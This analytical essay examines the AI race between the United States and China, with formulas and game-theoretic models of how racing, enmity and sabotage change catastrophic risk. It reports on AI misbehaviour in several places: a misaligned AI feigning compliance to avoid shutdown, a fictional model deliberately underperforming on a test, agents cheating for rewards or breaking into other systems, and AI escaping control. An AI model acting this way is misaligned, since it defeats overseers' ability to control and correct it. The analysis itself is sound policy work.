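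Safety researchers need access to advanced models, which is a good argument against stopping far from the frontier, but they don't need a new model every few months. If all the leading developers paused now, researchers would still have today's models, which they are far from understanding. OpenAI did some of this work during its own slowdown, when it held back its largest training run and used smaller ones to study how models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. Extra time becomes less useful once researchers have learned most of what they can from existing models. Developers could then move on to somewhat stronger models and pause again.

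A pause can also have side effects. If chip production continues, developers may have enough computing power by the end to make a larger and less predictable leap. In another chapter of the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when governments can easily misjudge one another. She is mostly concerned with war, which is not part of Δ, but she also says that slow, fragmented development could produce a patchwork of secret "almost-AGIs" that fail in unpredictable ways. She proposes moving quickly but openly, with tracked chips and audited hardware. Racing makes that openness harder because, as she concedes, a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may put itself at a disadvantage.

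### How far effort changes the risk

These arguments all depend on how much a given amount of extra care lowers the risk. A 2023 essay in Time lists "how much safety is bought by going slower" among the facts that determine whether rushing makes sense. If racing means six fewer months of alignment research and each month would have removed 0.1 percentage points of risk, Δ is 0.6 points. If each month would have removed 3 points, Δ is 18 points. People can therefore roughly agree on how many months of research racing would lose and still disagree thirtyfold about Δ.

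Effort might matter little because alignment is easy. Today's models usually do what people ask, developers have a commercial reason to fix the ones that don't, and the failures of 2026 caused no catastrophe and led to better safeguards. If this continues, even a hurried developer will probably build an AGI that stays under control, and Δ is close to zero.

Alignment might also be so hard that extra effort makes little difference. A superintelligence might find a way around any safeguard that people could devise, and humanity might get only one attempt. Six more months of research would then barely reduce the risk, so Δ is again close to zero, although the total risk is close to 100%. But this applies only to modest delays. Someone who thinks a three-month pause is pointless can consistently favour a thirty-year halt, because that might be long enough to solve the problem.

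Δ is large only if alignment is hard enough for hurried developers to fail and easy enough for careful ones to succeed. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on this too. If a lead is valuable because it leaves time for alignment, then time spent on alignment must lower the risk considerably, and skipping that work to go faster must raise it.

Three people might agree about the risk in each of these cases but disagree about which case is likely. If alignment is easy, they put the risk at 2% under restraint and 3% under racing. If it is moderately hard, they put it at 20% and 50%, and if it is very hard, at 95% and 97%. These numbers are illustrative. The break-even risk in the last column is again calculated by assuming that a rival victory is worth half as much as one's own (v = 0.5), that a restrained country has a 60% chance of being first, and that racing adds 20 points to that chance.

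| Chance that alignment is easy / middling / very hard | Risk under restraint | Risk under racing | Δ (points) | Break-even risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 10% / 10% | 13.1% | 17.1% | 4.0 | 9.7 |
| 50% / 10% / 40% | 41.0% | 45.3% | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 10% / 80% / 10% | 25.7% | 50.0% | 24.3 | 8.3 |

The person in the middle row fears AI much more than the person in the top row does, but both should favour racing because neither thinks restraint would help much. The person in the bottom row should reject racing, despite giving it about the same chance of catastrophe as the person in the middle row does.

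### Why total risk is not added risk

Surveys ask experts about the total risk from AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median was 10% when the question specified that the cause was people's inability to control AI. Different groups answered the two questions, but the more specific outcome can't be more likely, so the answers are not precise measurements. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, was 0.38%.

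Both surveys predate the events of 2026, so opinions may have changed since. Some people who build these systems give higher figures. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post reports that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of disaster at about 15–25%.

None of these figures estimates Δ. A researcher who answers 5% may think racing causes nearly all of the danger, or almost none of it. She may also be averaging over futures in which governments race and ones in which they cooperate. To get even her subjective estimate of Δ, a survey would have to ask her for two probabilities, one if her country races and one if it follows a specific policy of restraint.

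The total risk is still an upper limit on the risk that racing adds. If she means that the risk is 5% if countries race, Δ is at most 5 points, and under the table's assumptions she should favour racing even if racing adds all 5. If she thinks a rival victory would be four-fifths as good as her own side's (v = 0.8), restraint is better only if racing adds more than about 4.1 of the 5 points. If she put the risk under racing at 25% and v at 0.5, racing would have to add more than 9.4 of the 25. A low enough estimate of total risk can therefore be enough to favour racing, but a high estimate is not enough to favour restraint, because racing may add only a small part of that risk.

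Researchers cannot measure Δ, the risk that racing adds, directly because they cannot observe a second world in which the same countries hold back. They can measure how much safety work competitors give up, such as weeks of testing, the share of computing power used for monitoring, or the number of people working on alignment. But to convert those figures into percentage points of risk, they would have to know how hard alignment is.

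## Whether a rival's AGI would be more likely to escape control

The danger from AGI may depend on who builds it as well as how fast they build it. Many Americans who fear a Chinese lead worry that Chinese developers would be less careful and more likely to lose control of their AGI. This is a worry about misalignment, and it would be just as serious if China were a democracy. A separate fear is that the Chinese Communist Party would use AGI to rule the world. The Party could do so only if its developers controlled the AGI, so one Chinese victory could not lead to both outcomes.

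### Which fear people mean

In one forum exchange, somebody asked why a Chinese victory would carry a higher risk of extinction than an American one. The questioner expected that governments would eventually have to shut down or take over profitable, popular AI projects, and would not have bet on the United States to do it. One participant replied that most people who prefer an American victory aren't thinking about extinction, but expect the far future to be worth less under Chinese control.

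Another participant had seen people switch between the two justifications, telling one audience that a Chinese lead made an AI takeover more likely and another that the problem was Chinese values. This participant guessed that such people usually have some other reason for their view and offer whichever justification they think will persuade the listener. Others gave weight to both justifications, and one divided the harm between them fairly evenly.

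A person can sincerely fear both that China would lose control of an AGI and that the Chinese Communist Party would mistreat foreigners if it kept control, so switching between the two arguments doesn't prove bad faith. But each fear needs its own evidence. The Party's treatment of the Uyghurs is weak evidence of whether a laboratory in Hangzhou could control an AGI. Nor can we learn much from the laboratory's test results about how the Party would treat foreigners.

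The two fears also combine in a way that people who cite both may not expect. Suppose that without a race the risk of misaligned catastrophe is p if one's own side builds AGI first and q if the rival does, and that haste adds h to either figure. With w, g and v as before, racing is better when

h < g[(1 − p) − (1 − q)v] / [v + (w + g)(1 − v)].

The bracketed term in the numerator is the value of one's own side finishing first instead of the rival. If p and q are equal, the formula reduces to the earlier one. The total added risk, Δ, is h − g(q − p), so with p at 10%, q at 30% and g at 20 points, the rival's carelessness subtracts 4 percentage points from the risk that haste adds.

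The table gives the largest h, in percentage points, at which racing is still worthwhile. As in the earlier examples, a restrained country has a 60% chance of being first, and racing adds 20 points. The country's own risk, p, is 10% throughout.

| Rival-world value v | q = 5% | q = 10% | q = 20% | q = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.9 | 3.75 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 9.4 | 10 | 11.1 | 12.2 |
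| 0 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |

If Chinese developers are more careless, even someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as good as an American one (v = 1) can have a reason to race. Their carelessness makes no difference to someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction (v = 0), because she loses everything whether or not they keep control. The argument from carelessness should therefore matter most to the people who fear Chinese rule least. Someone who argues at full strength from both Chinese carelessness and the badness of Chinese rule is partly counting the same loss twice, since a rival that is likely to lose control of its AGI is unlikely to rule with it.

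If the rival is more cautious, its lower risk counts against racing. At v = 0.8, a rival's risk of 5% instead of 10% lowers the limit from 3.75 points to 2.9. The whole case for racing reverses only if one's own side is very dangerous. An American who puts the risk at 40% for an American AGI and 20% for a Chinese one, with v at 0.8, values an American first place at 0.6 and a Chinese one at 0.64, so she should hope that China wins. But if the American risk is 10%, an American first place is worth 0.9, and a Chinese one is worth at most 0.8, however cautious China is.

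### Why a Chinese project might be more dangerous

China probably has far fewer people working on catastrophic misalignment. Much of what Chinese developers call safety research aims to stop chatbots from inventing facts or saying something politically unacceptable. Still, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety research firm, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of advanced AI in the six months before May 2024, with 11 research groups writing a substantial share. The shortage of researchers, like haste, matters most if alignment is moderately hard.

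Censorship might add to the danger. Chinese developers have to train their models to avoid certain subjects, and some people worry that this teaches the models to deceive. Researchers auditing a DeepSeek model found that politically sensitive material often appeared in its internal reasoning but not in its answer. But American models also withhold things they know, such as how to make methamphetamine, and so far there is little sign that censorship makes models better liars. A LessWrong essay of June 2026 cites a comparison of open models in which the Chinese GLM-5 had a deception rate of 14.5%, while OpenAI's two open models had rates of 47% and 59%. In an older test, a game with hidden roles, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o deceived more skilfully than any Chinese model. Neither test would reveal a model hiding a long-term goal, which is the case that matters most here.

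It is also harder to raise warnings in China. An American engineer who thinks her laboratory is reckless can go to a newspaper, a court or Congress, while a Chinese engineer would have to report privately to authorities who may not want bad news. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, which imagines how an AI treaty might fail, describes Chinese regulators who gradually give way to laboratories and local officials, first over an underreported training run and then over a model that deliberately underperforms on a test. The scenario is fictional, but Soviet officials did conceal the Chernobyl accident at first. Secrecy would also prevent developers elsewhere from learning from a Chinese near-disaster.

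Finally, a Chinese lead would probably be narrow. The United States has so many more chips that if China reached AGI first, American companies would most likely be close behind, and neither side would have time to spare. One participant in the forum exchange gave this as part of the reason a Chinese victory is associated with a higher risk of AI takeover. But that risk comes from the closeness of the race, so a narrow American victory would carry it too. To judge whether Chinese developers are more careless, one should compare a Chinese win by two months with an American win by two months. Comparing it with an American win by a year would mistake the haste caused by a close race for Chinese carelessness.

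Another participant doubted that the choice is between an American AGI and a Chinese one. They saw a more realistic choice between China building its own 6–12 months after the United States and building it 3–6 months after. Unless the United States used its lead to stop a careless Chinese project or make it safer, that project could still cause a catastrophe, and winning the race would remove less of the rival's risk than the formula implies.

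### The Party's fear of losing control

The main argument for expecting *less* risk from China is that the Communist Party's determination to keep power, which makes a rival victory frightening, also gives it a reason to keep AI under control. Victor Shih, who studies Chinese elite politics, made this argument in a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the Party is very afraid that somebody, abroad or even within its own ranks, will use AI to usurp its power, so it regards developing the brakes as just as important as developing the AI. He pointed to a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier he considers responsible for AI, who said that China should not go all out on investment without knowing what the brakes are.

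Shih expected the Party to place people in every government agency and company that uses advanced AI, with the job of stopping it if necessary. He was "all but certain" that somebody at DeepSeek's headquarters could already shut down its AI, because every major Chinese internet company has a team with that job.

The LessWrong essay applies this to misalignment. Its author had assumed that a repressive government would be the worse winner, but Shih's account reversed that view for this risk. The essay argues that a regime obsessed with keeping power should see a data centre full of brilliant, independent minds as a threat comparable to an invasion. The more cynical one is about the Party's motives, the more one can trust it to guard against an AI that answers to nobody. By contrast, the author expected the American government to step in only after a public outcry, perhaps when a dangerous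 model had already escaped.

When Patel asked what would make the Party's people pull the plug, Shih's first example was an AI that produced material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could remove it. Censors know how to look for such material, but a misaligned system capable of planning would have every reason to repeat the Party line until nobody could switch it off. The Party's fear gives it a motive to prevent a loss of control, but that helps only if officials know beforehand what a loss of control would look like. Shih also said the leadership was very enthusiastic about DeepSeek and wanted to help it find chips.

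The power to halt an AI project is of limited use to officials who can't evaluate it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both the United States and China, the people who know most about testing advanced models often lack authority, and the officials with authority lack the specialised capacity to evaluate them. The Chinese government could probably close a laboratory faster than the American government could, because it faces less resistance from courts and lobbyists. That speed would help in an obvious emergency, but if a model had behaved strangely and its developer said the problem was fixed, officials would have to rely on the developer's judgement.

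China's habit of releasing its best models openly weakens the argument further, because nobody can shut down a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the release of three earlier models that Beijing did not consider this an unacceptable risk. A government preoccupied with uncontrollable AI would presumably have been more worried. However, Chinese officials may think today's models are too weak to be dangerous on their own, in which case they could stop the release of weights before AGI arrived.

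The essay's other evidence is that China has recently accepted slower progress for the sake of other goals. Besides turning away Nvidia's H200 chips, the government publicised court rulings that protect workers whose employers want to replace them with AI, which makes AI less profitable to adopt. Its rules on humanlike companions, which took effect in July 2026, ban virtual partners and relatives for minors. These policies count against the idea that Beijing will sacrifice anything for speed, but they are weak evidence that it would stop if it suspected an AI was misaligned, because they protect things it already understood and valued, such as Huawei's sales, jobs and children. Even the companion rules made concessions to companies. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that the final version dropped requirements that companies would have struggled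 to meet at scale.

### What the laboratories have done

Chinese laboratories have so far published less than American ones about how they would handle a dangerous model. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers from several countries promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in October 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed had kept this promise, although compliance elsewhere was also uneven. DeepSeek was missing from the second round of a separate set of Chinese commitments. The exception was the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which worked with Concordia AI and published a risk-reduction strategy and results from its own evaluations.

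The most recent first-hand account, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), is not much more encouraging. It covers the World AI Conference held in Shanghai that July. Alvin Wang Graylin found that the leading laboratories treated safety as a matter of complying with government rules, which they already thought burdensome, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Some of the people he spoke to blamed American chip restrictions, since a laboratory short of computing power has less to spare for testing. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is plausible. It leaves Washington with a dilemma, because export controls lengthen the American lead but may also make Chinese developers more careless.

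There are some signs of change. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the hacking risk. In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered ByteDance's new safety department and DeepSeek's efforts to stop its agents from cheating to earn rewards. Such cheating is a small-scale form of misalignment, so DeepSeek's work is more directly relevant to loss of control than Z.ai's delay is.

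American models have done better in independent tests, at least among older models. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* presents results from Concordia AI's platform, which scores models for the risk they pose in hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk in all four areas. The hacking risk of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early, then declined. Across all developers, the highest loss-of-control risk score rose 50% in a year, the largest increase of the four areas. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

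These scores come from a Chinese firm, so national bias probably does not explain the American advantage. But they measure how models behave in tests, and agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 even though the two companies' models scored well. These incidents do not show that American laboratories are more careless than Chinese ones, because a Chinese laboratory might never have disclosed a similar accident.

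### What Chinese regulators have done

Official Chinese documents have mentioned the loss of human control for several years. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025), the first version of the national AI safety framework included, as an extreme scenario, an AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control. A second version followed in September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models in a new roadmap from the country's most influential AI standards body. A third version of the framework appeared in September 2026. That same month, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk.

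In July 2026 Xi Jinping referred to AI "loss of control" at the Shanghai conference, his first known mention of it as a danger specific to AI. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati cautions that Xi may not mean what Western researchers mean by misalignment. An essay in the Party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech had used a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving people's judgment and power. Kendra Schaefer expects the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Xiaomeng Lu thinks China's leaders ignored the safety of the underlying models while Chinese models lagged, and began to take it seriously as those models approached the frontier. If she is right, China would become more cautious as it came closer to winning the race.

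For now, few of these concerns have become binding requirements. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how a state-backed institute *invites* companies to register for its tests. After visiting Shanghai, Triolo was more impressed than Graylin by China's growing network of evaluators, and he considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable of them. Yet he found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand to see a company's model before release, and it builds competing models itself. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term.

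The word "safety" also covers much that has nothing to do with misalignment. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has argued that China cares about the same AI risks as America. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* objects that a substantial part of the official tests for Chinese models measures conformity with the Party's definition of safety. People close to the regulators told Graylin that in practice the term means security and control of information. An AGI could pass all such tests and still pursue goals that nobody intended.

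AGI built tomorrow by China's current laboratories would probably be more likely to escape control than AGI built by OpenAI or Anthropic, mainly because fewer people there are working on the problem and nobody outside a company can insist on checking its work. But China is behind, and by the time it could build AGI first, its government may be far more involved. Whether that would make the project safer depends on whether officials who fear losing power learn to recognise the threat from AI even when it doesn't look like political dissent.

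A strategist in Beijing could apply the same formula to the United States. She might point out that American agents attacked Hugging Face and that, as Axios reports, the company investigated the breach with a Chinese model after American ones refused to help. The earlier example put the risk at 10% whoever won, so the most added risk she should accept from haste was 12.9 points. If she raises the figure for an American AGI to 20% and keeps her other estimates, that limit rises to 14.3 points.

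## How fear of the rival's victory changes the race

The break-even calculations so far treat the other country's conduct as fixed. A strategist estimates how bad the rival's victory would be and how much risk haste adds, then compares the two as though they were independent. But the rival is making a similar comparison about the strategist's country. The more each country fears the other's victory, the more safety it will give up to prevent it, so part of the risk from haste comes from that fear.

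### Enmity and the choice of safety

Armstrong and colleagues put this connection into a model in 2013. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

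A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and v = 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where v is the rival-world value and e is enmity.

Suppose that n teams have all chosen the same s and that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting another team win, since a safe win brings 1 instead of 1 − e. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases its AI is now more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

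se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this value is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, doubling either the enmity or the number of teams halves the safety of the winning AI.

The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with μ = 1. At that value, the largest possible gap in capability counts for as much as abandoning every precaution.

| Teams | v | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
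|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the first column, the risk rises from 0% to 50% when two teams go from seeing a rival's win as half as bad as a disaster to seeing it as equally bad, even though the technology is the same in both rows. If capability counts for twice as much (μ = 2), cutting corners has less effect on who wins, so the risk for the two most hostile teams falls to 0%, 33% and 42% in the three columns.

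The effect of information surprised the modellers. When every team can see the others' capability, the best team always wins, but it has to cut its safety until the second team gains nothing by overtaking it. Suppose that the best team is ahead by 0.2 and that e is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6, the second team would get 0.3 by letting it win, but almost 0.4 by cutting its own safety to just below 0.4 and overtaking. If the leader cuts its safety to 0.4, the second team gets 0.2 either way and has no reason to overtake. Close races are therefore dangerous, because a smaller lead forces the leader to cut safety further. When teams know only their own capability, the weak teams take the risks. Extra teams can then make the race safer if capability matters enough, because the winner of a crowded race is rarely weak.

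Plans for mutual restraint rely on inspections, which can report how capable a country is and whether it is keeping a promise. The model's result seems to count against only the first kind of report, because its teams have no promises to keep. Tan expects monitoring to help at first and then to hurt. While monitoring shows that a rival is years from AGI, the leader can be careful. But a laggard that learns its rival is about to finish may deploy an unsafe system of its own first.

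In later models, the race unfolds over time. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), knowledge grows partly by chance, so the player who is behind can overtake the leader. In each period, a player can build the technology or wait until it understands it better. Enmity again affects how far the players cut corners, as do their relative knowledge and how much performance they must sacrifice for safety.

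### Three games from the same risks

A simpler example shows that fear can change the kind of game two countries are playing. Each chooses to race or show restraint. The figures are invented and the same for both countries. The chance of misaligned catastrophe is 10% if neither races, 25% if one does and 35% if both do. If there is no catastrophe, a lone racer always wins, and if both race or neither does, each has an even chance of winning.

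If both countries hold back, each has an expected payoff of 0.9 × (1 + v)/2, because there is a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe and then an equal chance of getting 1 or v. If only one races, its expected payoff is 0.75 and its rival's is 0.75v. If both race, each can expect 0.65 × (1 + v)/2.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff at v = 0.5 | Payoff at v = 0.7 | Payoff at v = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
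| Both show restraint | 10% | 0.675 | 0.765 | 0.810 |
| Only one's own country races | 25% | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Only the rival races | 25% | 0.375 | 0.525 | 0.600 |
| Both race | 35% | 0.488 | 0.553 | 0.585 |

At v = 0.5, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing yields 0.750 instead of 0.675 against a restrained rival, and 0.488 instead of 0.375 against one that races. Both therefore race and get 0.488, although they could each have had 0.675 if both had held back, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. When both race, they are still equally likely to win. Each country's chance of winning falls from 45% to 32.5%, so the rival's victory does become less likely, but only because a catastrophe becomes more likely.

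At v = 0.7, a country does better to hold back if the other holds back (0.765 against 0.750) and to race if the other races (0.553 against 0.525). Once both are doing the same thing, neither has a reason to change course. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other will turn up. Whether the countries hold back or race depends on how much they trust each other. At v = 0.7, a country should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 65% likely to do so. That threshold is 86% at v = 0.68 and 14% at v = 0.75.

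At v = 0.8, restraint is better whether or not the rival races, though only narrowly if it does (0.600 against 0.585). The country would still prefer to win, but joining the race adds 10 percentage points of risk, which outweighs the benefit of an even chance of winning. Two such countries hold back without needing to trust each other. Some writers call this a harmony game.

With these risks, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when v passes 0.67, and the stag hunt becomes a harmony game when v passes about 0.76. A modest change of opinion about life under the other side's AGI can therefore move the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 35%.

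The inequality leads to the same conclusions when applied to a single country's choice. At v = 0.5, racing against a restrained rival adds 15 points of risk, which is below the break-even level of 22.5 points, so racing looks justified. But the rival reasons in the same way. Although each country's calculation about its own choice is sound, once both have acted, the risk is 25 points higher and neither is more likely than before to beat the other.

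These results depend on how much danger racing adds. If each racer added only 2 points, so that the risk was 12% with one racer and 14% with two, anyone whose v was below about 0.96 would do better to race whether or not the rival raced, and nearly everyone would be in a prisoner's dilemma. If the second racer added no danger beyond the first's, anyone who preferred to win would do better to race against a racing rival, and harmony would disappear.

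### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Abraham and colleagues assume this about the second racer, so in their model a country's best response to a rival that races is always to race too. Only two games are then possible. If (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from outrunning a cautious rival, is greater than the cost c to both countries when either accelerates, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, where mutual caution is also stable.

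Suppose that being first is worth 10 and being second 4. Two countries that make the same choice are equally likely to win, but a cautious country has a 20% chance against an accelerated one. Accelerating alone therefore gains a country 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, before subtracting c, the loss each country expects from misalignment if either or both accelerate. When c is 1, a country gets 7 if both are cautious and 7.8 if it alone accelerates, so it is tempted to accelerate. When c is 3, accelerating alone brings only 5.8, so a country does better to stay cautious if the other does. But if the other accelerates, staying cautious brings 2.2 and accelerating brings 4, so a country still has to be sure the other will be cautious before it holds back.

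Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose a pace and keep to it until AGI arrives, earning something from ordinary AI along the way. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C what each country earns per round when both are cautious, and F what a country earns by accelerating alone. Mutual caution is stable if

[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

With c at 1, the second bracket is 0.8. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving each round, the payoff from caution must exceed the payoff from sprinting by at least 0.8 per round. If the chance is 10%, an advantage of about 0.09 is enough. Believing that AGI is near therefore makes cooperation harder, at least when the gain from winning exceeds the danger. When c is 3, the bracket is negative and the same belief makes cooperation easier, because the danger then exceeds the gain.

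Countries that can change their pace can also cooperate by each promising to stay cautious until the other accelerates, and then to accelerate permanently. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one period and both countries do better when both are cautious than when both rush, the fear of losing that benefit can keep them cautious. The threat works only if each can see what the other is doing.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* compares racing with a pause in which nobody builds superintelligence. The post responds to Hunter Ash's argument that deterrence can't work for AGI as it does for nuclear weapons. On that argument, a country can build a bomb without using it, but building AGI is the same act as using it, and the loser can't retaliate. The post replies that the *use* of nuclear weapons is already a stag hunt, in which the threat of retaliation deters a first strike. It argues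 that AI has a similar structure, except that a country is deterred from building alone by the chance that its own system destroys it. If that chance is high enough, neither country wants to build while the other abstains.

How bad it is to lose doesn't affect the point at which the post's prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, because nobody loses under a mutual pause. It does matter in the worked example, because somebody builds AGI anyway and a country that holds back still faces a 45% chance of rival victory.

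Even in the post's game, though, the fear of losing affects how much countries must trust each other to pause. The post values winning at 1, losing at −1, doom at −9 and a world without superintelligence at 0. If the chance of doom is 20%, a country should pause when it is at least 44% sure that the other will. If losing is five times as bad, which lowers v from 0.8 to 0.4, the game is still a stag hunt, but a country has to be 71% sure. The post says that a treaty between such countries would strictly need no enforcement, only assurance that both are complying. They would need more assurance the more each feared the other's victory.

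Fear of losing can even help preserve an agreement. A country that breaks an agreement may start a race and then lose it, and the less it minds losing, the less this risk deters it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), on building verification into chips, includes a race model in which v, the value of a decisive defeat by a rival, is 0, the same as a catastrophe. The paper says this is probably unrealistic, since states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs, and that correcting it could make cheating more tempting in some cases, particularly when the chance of doom is low. Suppose that winning is worth 1, a world without AGI is worth 0.9, and breaking the agreement leads to an even race with a 5% risk of catastrophe. If v = 0, that race is worth 0.475 and the country keeps its word. If v = 0.9, the race is worth about 0.903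 and the country is slightly tempted to cheat.

Fear of a rival's victory pushes a country towards racing when restraint would leave the rival a good chance of winning, or when the country doubts that the rival will hold back. If both countries already trust an agreement that stops anyone from winning, fear of what would follow its collapse can keep them in it.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the prisoner's dilemma by another route. It assumes that states at odds with each other value being ahead more than being safe, because domination is an immediate danger and misalignment a future one. Any country that slows down for safety then loses security if its opponent doesn't slow down too, so they all cut alignment to the minimum. This may well describe how frightened governments behave, but it is a weaker argument that they are acting in their own interest. A race that ends in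 a loss of control also ends their security, and that could happen as soon as a rival's victory would have.

### Racing in the face of acknowledged danger

Governments and companies have sped up while their own experts warned of disaster. Tan offers an explanation that holds even if everyone believes the warnings. In Tan's model, each player compares deploying AGI first with coming second. The value of AGI is V, the chance that it is aligned is π, the cost of deploying it is I and the loss from a catastrophe is D. If the winner takes everything, the first player gets πV − (1 − π)D − I and the second gets −(1 − π)D. Both payoffs include the same expected loss from catastrophe, so a player prefers to go first whenever πV is greater than I.

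Suppose that π is 80%, I is 1 and D is 100. Going first is better than coming second when V exceeds 1.25, but it is better than having no AGI only when V exceeds 26.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where a country deploys although it expects to be worse off than if AGI had never come. At V = 10, for example, the first player can expect −13 and the second −20. Doubling D to 200 raises the upper limit to 51.25 but leaves the lower one at 1.25, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger without delaying deployment.

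Even a player that deployed only when its own expected gain was positive would deploy too early for the two countries together, because it counts its own loss from a catastrophe but not the rival's. Counting both losses puts the right threshold at 51.25 when D is 100.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't launch its missiles survives if the other side doesn't launch either, so both sides have a stronger reason to wait when the war would be more terrible. In the race he describes, waiting doesn't protect a country, because its rival deploys instead and a misaligned AGI harms everybody.

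The argument depends mostly on that last step. The second player gets −20 only because somebody deploys. If both waited, both would get 0, which is better than the −13 from going first. With the choice to wait restored, the suicide region is a stag hunt, in which each player's best reply is to do what the other does. So Tan and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describe much the same payoffs, but differ on whether either side can count on the other to wait. Tan acknowledges this, saying that Abraham and colleagues model countries that have yet to begin, whereas in his race the opponent's acceleration is the default.

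Explanations other than his could also account for recent history. American and Chinese developers did accelerate in 2024 and 2025 while researchers warned of the danger, as he points out, but they might have done so because they doubted the warnings or because the business was profitable. He also predicts that "warning shots", disasters short of extinction, will fail to slow the race because they leave the prize for winning intact. The pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are some evidence against this, although both companies resumed work within weeks and neither is a state.

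Tan's main remedy is to share the prize. If the second player receives a share S of the value, going first is less attractive, and with the figures above a share of about 49% removes the suicide region altogether. A large enough fine on unsafe deployment would also work in theory, but guaranteeing it would require a deposit of twice the cost of a global catastrophe, which Tan concedes nobody could post. Sharing the prize amounts to raising the loser's v. Armstrong and colleagues suggest ways to do this during the race, such as sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, which reduce enmity.

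### Sabotage

Besides racing or holding back, a country that is losing can sabotage the other side's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed deterrence by this threat under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If governments believed the threat, racing alone would be less rewarding in the worked example. Suppose successful sabotage wipes out a lone racer's head start, making the odds even again, and leaves the risk of catastrophe at 25%. At v = 0.5, successful sabotage lowers the lone racer's payoff from 0.750 to 0.563. If sabotage succeeds more than 40% of the time, racing against a restrained rival has a lower payoff than restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. This calculation leaves out the danger that sabotage starts a war.

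*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay whose author had earlier criticised the idea with two colleagues at RAND, argues that the threat is not credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. If so, the threat should not deter governments, though they may still try to delay each other's projects through smaller acts of sabotage.

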